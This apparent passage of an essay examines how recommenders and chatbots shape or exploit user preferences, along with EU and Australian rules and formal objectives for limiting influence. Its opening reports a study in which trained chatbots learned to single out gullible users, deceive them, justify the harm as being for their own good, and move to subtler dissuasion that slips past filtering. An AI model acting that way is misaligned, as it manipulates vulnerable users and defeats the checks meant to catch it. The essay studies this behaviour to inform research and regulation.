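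The chatbot could target gullible users without being told who they were. In one variant, conversations with gullible and other users began identically, so the chatbot could tell them apart only by what came later. It made more mistakes without that information, but 75% of its conversations with gullible users were harmful, compared with 20% of those with other users.

The remedies Williams and colleagues tried worked poorly. Adding safety training data did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when it made up three quarters of the total. Having another model remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped, but in the booking setting the chatbot stopped lying and instead learned to talk users out of booking, which is harder to detect. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language often showed no change after the harmful training, including when 2% of users were susceptible.

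The researchers also asked a trained model to write out its reasoning before it replied. The model nearly always justified harmful advice as being for the user's own good, and it often described a willingness to deceive them. The team acknowledges that this written reasoning may not reflect how the model actually reaches its answer, so it may not be direct evidence of intent. The model also treated the same person differently when the researchers changed only her character traits, which is better evidence.

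These results are alarming, but they don't show that a chatbot or feed changes what people want. The researchers call the behaviour "feedback gaming" rather than "tampering" because the chatbot exploits the way users already give ratings and doesn't alter their preferences. The advice setting comes closest to steering, since the chatbot learned to play down the risks of activities like gambling when simulated users who went ahead had a good experience and then rated the chatbot more highly. The researchers admit that this setup is unrealistic.

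All the users were simulated, and the team chose settings where it expected trouble. Most of the training covered only one or two exchanges. When the team tried up to ten, training became unstable and the harmful behaviour did not increase significantly, so the experiments provide little evidence about planning over months. But they make it more plausible that a recommender could single out susceptible users. Like the chatbot, a recommender has each person's history alongside their reactions, whereas a model trained on paid raters' feedback usually has no information about the individual rater.

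### The EU's ban on manipulative techniques

Since February 2025, Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act has banned certain uses of AI outright, including harmful manipulation. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) divide this part of the ban into four conditions, all of which a case must meet:

- Someone places the system on the EU market, puts it into service or uses it.
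- The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
- These techniques have the objective or the effect of materially distorting people's behaviour. They must appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, and lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have taken.
- The distorted behaviour causes someone significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

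The EU AI Act's ban on "purposefully" manipulative techniques may still cover a recommender whose designers meant no harm. While the law was a draft, *Strengthening the EU AI Act* proposed using a system's own intent, in the sense of Carroll, Chan and colleagues, to separate purposeful from incidental manipulation. The Commission now takes a similar view in its guidelines. It says the ban covers systems that manipulate people without any human intending it, and cites Carroll, Chan and colleagues for the example of a system that learns manipulation from its training data. It exempts "merely incidental" behaviour, as long as the provider has taken appropriate precautions where significant harm is reasonably likely. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the law authoritatively.

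An engagement-trained feed clearly meets the first condition. The planner probably meets the second, but the greedy loop probably doesn't. A planner that has learned to change people because doing so increases its reward could count as a system that "objectively" aims to influence them, whereas the loop's effects look incidental.

The third condition is hard to apply to changes in taste. A woman who has come to love baking and chooses a baking video knows what she is choosing. But the Commission says that an informed decision requires understanding how the system might affect one's behaviour, and few users understand that. Even if they did, the company could still be in breach, because the ban also covers influences that people notice but can't resist. The authorities would normally consider an average member of the affected group, but they may consider specific individuals instead when the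 manipulation is highly personalised. This would matter for a system that behaves badly with only 2% of its users.

Most feeds would probably escape the ban because they don't meet its fourth condition, significant harm. Shifting someone's interest from gardening to baking, for example, does her no significant harm. But the Commission mentions addictive design, which can lead to anxiety, depression and insomnia, and says that duration, cumulative effects and the vulnerability of children all count. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) makes a similar argument about feeds: recommendations that keep people on a platform when they want to leave may at first only keep them from doing the laundry, but over time can take up years of their lives. A regulator would still need evidence connecting a particular technique to such harm, and even the sleep-reminder study didn't measure anyone's sleep or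 health.

The Commission also wants authorities to interpret the ban narrowly because breaking it carries the highest fines in the Act, up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is greater. The strongest case would therefore be against a company that could have foreseen that its long-horizon recommender would learn to keep susceptible people awake, and did nothing. A feed that falls outside the ban may still break other laws, such as the EU's data protection rules, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* points out.

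## Which changes should be prevented, and who should decide?

The EU's ban applies only where manipulation causes significant harm. Most changes in taste don't cause such harm, and many are welcome. A boy who finds mathematics dull might watch a few puzzle videos in his feed, be recommended more, and a year later be reading about prime numbers for fun. But a woman who used to read novels on the train might start seeing thirty-second clips in her feed. A year later she can't finish a chapter, and she wishes she didn't want the clips.

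The same recommender could have caused both changes by showing each person more of whatever they responded to, and both people's tastes may have moved equally far. Anyone who wants to prevent one change and allow the other has to decide whose judgement counts, which could be that of the person before the change, the person after it, the company or a regulator.

### No baseline is neutral

Judging a change by the person's initial tastes would protect the woman, but it would also keep the boy away from mathematics, since by those tastes every puzzle video was a poor recommendation. This standard gets worse the longer someone uses a service, because a man of forty would still be getting what he liked at fifteen.

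Researchers use random recommendations to approximate how preferences would shift naturally, but people don't normally get these. A boy without a feed would still have teachers, friends, television and a local library, and none of them would offer him a random sample of the world.

A random baseline can also lead to odd decisions. Suppose the recommender in the two-topic example scores each item by the tastes the user would have had at that point with random recommendations. Half of those recommendations would be about B, so her expected taste for B would rise from 20% by five percentage points per item and pass 50% at the eighth. The recommender would therefore show her A seven times and then switch to B, even though she has not seen any B items and would still click on only 20% of them.

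The company could instead ask people afterwards whether they are glad they changed. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) shows why this is risky. In one example, Alice has health problems and asks an AI assistant to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. If the company trains the assistant to maximise her eventual satisfaction, it may learn that soothing her worries about her health works better than encouraging good habits. She ends up eating badly and is truly satisfied. If the boy's later enthusiasm proves that his change was good, then Alice's satisfaction proves that hers was good too.

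### Reward functions that an AI can change

Carroll and colleagues build these problems into the mathematics. An ordinary Markov decision process has one reward function, which never changes. Their version, the dynamic-reward Markov decision process or DR-MDP, adds a set of possible "cognitive states", written θ. A person's cognitive state includes anything that affects how she judges what the AI does, such as her preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each θ has its own reward function R_θ, so the same event can be good by one and bad by another. The transition rule becomes

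T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

which is the probability that the situation becomes s′ and the person's cognitive state becomes θ′, if they are now s and θ and the AI takes action a.

In the two-topic example, θ is the user's click rate for B, which can take eight values from 20% to 90%. The best policy always shows A if judged by the 20% taste, but always shows B if judged by the 90% taste. Carroll and colleagues call a problem "normatively ambiguous" if, as here, no policy is best by every reward function the person could come to have.

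In their own example, an AI can turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist by showing him conspiracy theories. Bob would now score each showing −100, but after he changes he would score it +100. An AI that adds up his reactions as they happen loses 100 on the first showing and gains 100 on each later one, so it has an incentive to change him if it plans at least three steps ahead.

Most people would say Bob's original judgement should count. But Carroll and colleagues point out that a different story can fit the same numbers. If Bob hated the first lesson of a language course and loved all the later ones, many people would want the AI to continue. So the numbers alone can't always determine what the AI should do.

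### Eight objectives and their faults

To train an AI in such a setting, designers have to choose whose evaluations to add up. Carroll and colleagues compare eight options. The table applies them to the two-topic example with ten items, assuming the user would see only A if the recommender did nothing.

| Objective | What counts | Recommender shows | Main fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Her taste when she sees each item | B | Rewards changing her |
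| Final | Her taste at the end, applied to every item | B | Rewards changing her even more |
| Initial | Her taste at the start | A | Locks in old tastes |
| Natural shifts | The tastes she would have had without the recommender | A | Can't improve on what would have happened anyway |
| Constrained real-time | Her current taste, but the recommender may not alter how it develops | A | May allow little except doing nothing |
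| Myopic | Her reaction to the next item only | A | Can still change her, and works less well |
| Privileged | One taste that the designer considers correct | Depends on the designer | Somebody has to pick the taste |
| ParetoUD | Every taste she could come to have | A | Often allows only doing nothing |

Reinforcement-learning recommenders implicitly use the real-time objective, because they count each click when it happens. The final objective resembles the usual way of training chatbots, in which people judge an answer after reading it. The final objective rewards influence sooner. In the two-topic example, showing only B beats showing only A from the fourth item under the final objective, but only from the eighth under the real-time objective.

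Five of the eight objectives lead the recommender to show only A. That looks wise if B is conspiracy theories, but if B is mathematics, it would have kept the boy from discovering that he liked the subject.

The initial objective can even push people away from their initial tastes. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. An AI that serves this ambition will encourage him to write. Once he lives as a poet, he dislikes it and judges himself worse off at every step, but the AI keeps him at it because his original self would have approved.

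Changing how far ahead the AI plans doesn't solve the problem either. Carroll and colleagues prove that, for a simple class of cases with two reward functions, a real-time objective with a long enough horizon will reward influencing the person whenever their average reward afterwards is higher than the AI could achieve without influencing them. But a short horizon can reward clickbait, which gets clicks now but makes people trust the recommendations less later. A system that plans further ahead would learn to avoid it.

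ParetoUD is Carroll and colleagues' own proposal. It first keeps only the policies that are "unambiguously desirable", meaning at least as good as doing nothing under every reward function the person could come to have. It then discards any of these policies if another is at least as good under every reward function and better under at least one. A recommender that replaced badly made A videos with good ones could pass, because all of the user's possible selves would see an improvement. Introducing her to B would fail, because the self who clicks on only 20% of B items would prefer to be left alone. The rule ensures that no possible self is worse off than if the recommender did nothing, but it also prevents the recommender from giving the boy his puzzle videos.

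Carroll and colleagues assume that the AI knows people's reward functions and how they change, which no real company does. They argue that this strengthens their conclusion, since the difficulty remains even with perfect information. They are still "cautiously optimistic", because parents, teachers and friends help people who are changing in ways most of us accept, without a theory of which self should count.

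### Changing selves and sour grapes

Philosophers have long debated how a person should choose when the choice will change what she wants. In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), Richard Pettigrew develops one idea, which is to combine the judgements of a person's different selves, much as a committee combines the judgements of its members. Carroll and colleagues note that AI systems raise a similar problem, with the important difference that the AI can influence which selves there will be.

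In the two-topic example, the user's initial self would value ten B items at 2.0 clicks, and the self that results from seeing them would value them at 9.0. The average is 5.5, compared with 5.0 for ten A items. Giving both selves equal weight therefore still favours showing B, because the recommender has created a later self whose high valuation of B more than offsets the initial self's low one.

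Adaptive preferences are wants that adjust to what people can get. Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) takes its title from the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides that they were sour anyway. A listener whose music service never offers jazz may similarly conclude that she doesn't care for it. Her contentment is poor evidence that the service suits her, because she might have been just as content with many other selections. But adapting isn't always a mistake, as Donald Bruckner's *In Defense of Adaptive Preferences* (2009) argues. Someone who gives up on becoming a professional footballer and comes to love coaching children hasn't obviously deceived himself.

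If everyone's tastes adapt to their circumstances, we can't condemn a taste just because a feed helped form it. A better test may be whether the person would keep the taste if she knew how she had acquired it and had easy access to the alternatives. The boy's taste would probably pass this test, but the taste of the woman on the train probably would not, because she already wishes she were different.

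### A budget for influence

In the workshop paper *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) accept that AI systems will change people's preferences and propose limits on how they do so. An AI would try to improve a person's well-being, subject to five conditions. It should not set her short-term wants against her longer-term values, and she should endorse the outcome afterwards. The AI should also change her only by a limited amount, avoid making her factual beliefs less accurate, and keep her options open when it is unsure what she wants.

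The limit on change has two parts. At each step t, let Δ(t) be the distance between the preferences she is expected to have under the AI's policy and those she is expected to have under a baseline policy. Then

Δ(0) + Δ(1) + … + Δ(T) ≤ total budget

Δ(t) ≤ per-step limit, at every step

Suppose that in the two-topic example the baseline keeps the user's taste for B at 20%, and the total budget is 1. One B item shown first among ten raises her taste by 0.1 for all ten steps that follow, which uses the entire budget. The same item shown last uses only a tenth of it. Over a hundred items, a single B item at the start would use ten times the budget. Even a small change uses more of the budget the longer it lasts, so the boy's lasting love of mathematics would eventually exceed any budget. The budget therefore has no clear meaning until somebody also fixes the period it covers.

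Kanwal and Tran describe the per-step limit as a limit on the speed of change, but their formula caps the distance from the baseline. A limit of 0.1 would allow the user one B item and never a second, even ten years later. A limit on speed would compare each step with the one before. Set at 0.1 per item, it would let the recommender move her all the way to 90%, since no single B item moves her by more than 0.1.

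The formula also compares average preferences, which can hide large changes. If a policy would make a centrist strongly left-wing in half of simulated runs and strongly right-wing in the other half, her average position on a single left–right scale would stay in the centre, and the measured influence would be zero.

Kanwal and Tran leave the baseline, the measure of distance and the size of each limit open. They suggest that the right baseline depends on the context. Minimal intervention may suit some systems, but a teaching program might need to be compared with a human tutor. They also acknowledge that a no-intervention baseline is inadequate when a person's existing path includes addiction, discrimination or violence, because not intervening would then be harmful.

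Whether people endorse the outcome depends on their preferences at the end, so this condition alone has the same weakness as the final objective. Limiting how far the AI can change those preferences reduces the problem. The proposal is a sketch without experiments. Its most useful feature is that it requires designers to state choices they now make implicitly.

### Letting users steer

An alternative is to let users decide, and platforms have begun to offer them more controls. *How to train your algorithm* (Leech, 2026) describes an Instagram feature that lists the topics a user's Reels feed is meant to show and lets the user edit the list. On Threads, people can post "dear algo" requests for more or less of something, though the requests are public and their effect is temporary. *Social media fans direct algorithms to a different beat* (Decision Marketing) reports a consultancy's finding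 that 94% of regular users had done something to manage what their feeds showed them. This suggests that users want control, but not that their efforts worked.

People can also train a feed by choosing what to respond to. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) models the burden this places on them. In the model, the user's deliberate side (system 2) decides whether to engage with an item, and her impulsive side (system 1) decides how long she stays. The recommender maximizes engagement and infers the user's type from which items she accepts and refuses.

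One of Shirali's examples is a woman who wants calm music while she works but is also a fan of a distracting singer. Say she listens for 30 minutes when the app plays the singer and for 10 minutes when it plays calm music. If she accepts both every time, the app will play the singer. To make calm music the better choice for the app, she has to accept the singer less than one time in three. If she accepts one time in four, she listens for an average of 7.5 minutes each time the app offers the singer.

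Each time she refuses, she gives up some enjoyment now for better recommendations later. Suppose, for simplicity, that she loses 5 units of enjoyment by refusing the singer and the improved feed gives her 1 extra unit with each later song. Refusing is worthwhile only if she looks more than five songs ahead. Shirali proves that each type of user has such a critical horizon. Users who plan beyond it can steer the recommender towards what they want, and the rest end up serving the recommender's goal. The horizon can be long, especially when other users like the tempting item and so make it the app's default.

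A signal that takes a little effort to send shortens the horizon considerably. If the app offers a button that takes an extra click and has no other benefit, pressing it shows that the user really objects, so she no longer has to give up the music to make her point. Shirali also cites evidence from Haupt and colleagues that people already strategically exaggerate how they differ from other users.

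The model shows how much work user control involves, but it assumes that the user's interests stay fixed during a session. She knows what she wants and only has to get the feed to provide it. A feed that gradually made her prefer the singer would remove her reason to resist.

### Can people judge a feed that has shaped them?

Polls don't clearly show what users want. In 2026, YouGov's *Frequent social media users are more likely to prefer the algorithm* reported that 46% of Americans preferred chronological feeds and 26% preferred algorithmic ones. Among the heaviest social media users, 44% preferred algorithmic feeds and 38% preferred chronological ones.

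Sky TG24's *Feed social* (2026), an Italian article about what is probably the same YouGov poll, suggests that the most frequent users adapt to the algorithm and learn to like it. But people who like algorithmic feeds may simply use social media more. Age could also explain much of the pattern. In a January 2025 survey of 1,156 American adults, YouGov found that 51% of those under 30 preferred algorithmic feeds, compared with 16% of those 30 and over. In the younger group, 43% reported using social media at least five hours a day, compared with 13% of the older group.

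The same survey contains better evidence that using algorithmic feeds teaches people to like them. Between March 2023 and January 2025, the share of adults under 30 who preferred algorithmic feeds rose from 38% to 51%, and the share who spent five or more hours a day on social media rose from 32% to 43%. Both shares could also have risen because the algorithms improved or because young people moved to apps where a chronological feed makes little sense. The polls didn't follow the same people over time, so they can't separate these explanations.

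People's behavior doesn't settle the question either. Hutchinson (2026), in *Will removing algorithmic sorting improve social media?*, reports that Meta and other companies have repeatedly found that people say they prefer a feed without an algorithm but use it less. In the 2020 election experiments, people with chronological feeds also spent less time on Facebook and Instagram. A company can take this as proof that people really prefer the algorithm, while a critic can conclude that the algorithm keeps them longer than they would like.

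Even if a feed did teach its heaviest users to like it, that alone would make overruling them hard to justify, because people also learn to like coffee by drinking it. The case for doubting a choice is stronger if the same person would choose differently after a month away from the feed. Alice's request suggests a compromise in which an app lets users set their own limits but applies any later loosening only after a week. A late-night urge to see more arguments would then have to last a week, but a person who had really changed her mind could still loosen her limits.

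### Rules on the default feed

The European Union and Australia have both chosen to require an alternative feed without deciding which tastes are legitimate. Article 38 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to offer, for each recommender, at least one option that is not based on profiling, which means automatically using personal data to assess things such as someone's interests or behaviour. Article 27 requires platforms that offer several options to let users switch between them with a control that is easy to reach from the feed.

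The Act does not require the option without profiling to be the default, or to be chronological. A list of the most popular posts in the user's country could qualify. Such a list might still change tastes, and since everyone would see the same posts, it could push everyone's tastes in the same direction.

Australia's law goes further by requiring platforms to ask users which default feed they want. The government published a draft on 8 September 2026. According to the accompanying press release, the Prime Minister of Australia's *My feed, My Way* (2026), platforms must notify both new and existing users and let them choose a default feed with or without personalised recommendations. Some coverage, including Hutchinson's, overstated this as a move to chronological defaults. The government did not propose to turn algorithms off by default, according to UA.News' *Australia proposes switch to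 turn off algorithmic recommendations on social media*, a summary of BBC reporting from before the law passed. Pearlman (2026), in *Australia unveils landmark Bill to let social media users opt out*, reports that most experts would have preferred that people had to opt in to the algorithm.

Australia's Parliament passed the Digital Duty of Care Act on 25 November 2026, according to GeekRadar's *Australia’s online safety vote puts the default social feed in users’ hands* (2026). Khaama Press' *Australia Passes Digital Duty of Care Law for Tech Giants* reports that people over 16 will be able to choose their default feed and that the law takes effect twelve months after its passage. Companies that breach their duties could pay up to 5% of their global annual turnover or 109.2 million Australian dollars, whichever is greater. The Act also covers games and chatbots. Most of the opposition concerns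 its rules on harmful content, which critics fear will lead platforms to remove lawful posts.

How a platform offers a choice of feeds could matter as much as whether it offers one. UA.News reports that the government wanted the follow-only feed to be as convenient and complete as the algorithmic one, and the user's selection to stay in place until she changes it, even after she leaves the app. Without such rules, a platform could switch her back to the algorithmic feed every time she opened the app, or make the follow-only feed so unpleasant that few people would stay with it.

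Switching to a follow-only feed doesn't remove the algorithm's past influence. In the experiment on X, people who had used the algorithmic feed kept following the accounts they had found there, so a user who switches in 2027 may still see posts from accounts an algorithm led her to years earlier. The age limit could help in principle. Australia has barred under-16s from a number of social media apps since 2025, so a sixteen-year-old there could choose her feed before any recommender on those apps had shaped her tastes. But The Straits Times' *Australia says it won't let big tech have 'unfettered' access to kids* cites data from a parental-control app showing that under-16s were using Instagram and TikTok more, despite the ban.

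UA.News also mentions a survey in which nearly half of Australians were open to switching the algorithm off, but roughly two in three people from Generation Z wanted to keep it. When the law is introduced, platforms could test how much of this difference comes from familiarity. They could give a randomly chosen group of users a month with the follow-only feed before asking them to choose, and ask everyone else straight away. If the first group kept the follow-only feed much more often, many of the other users' choices probably reflected what they were used to.
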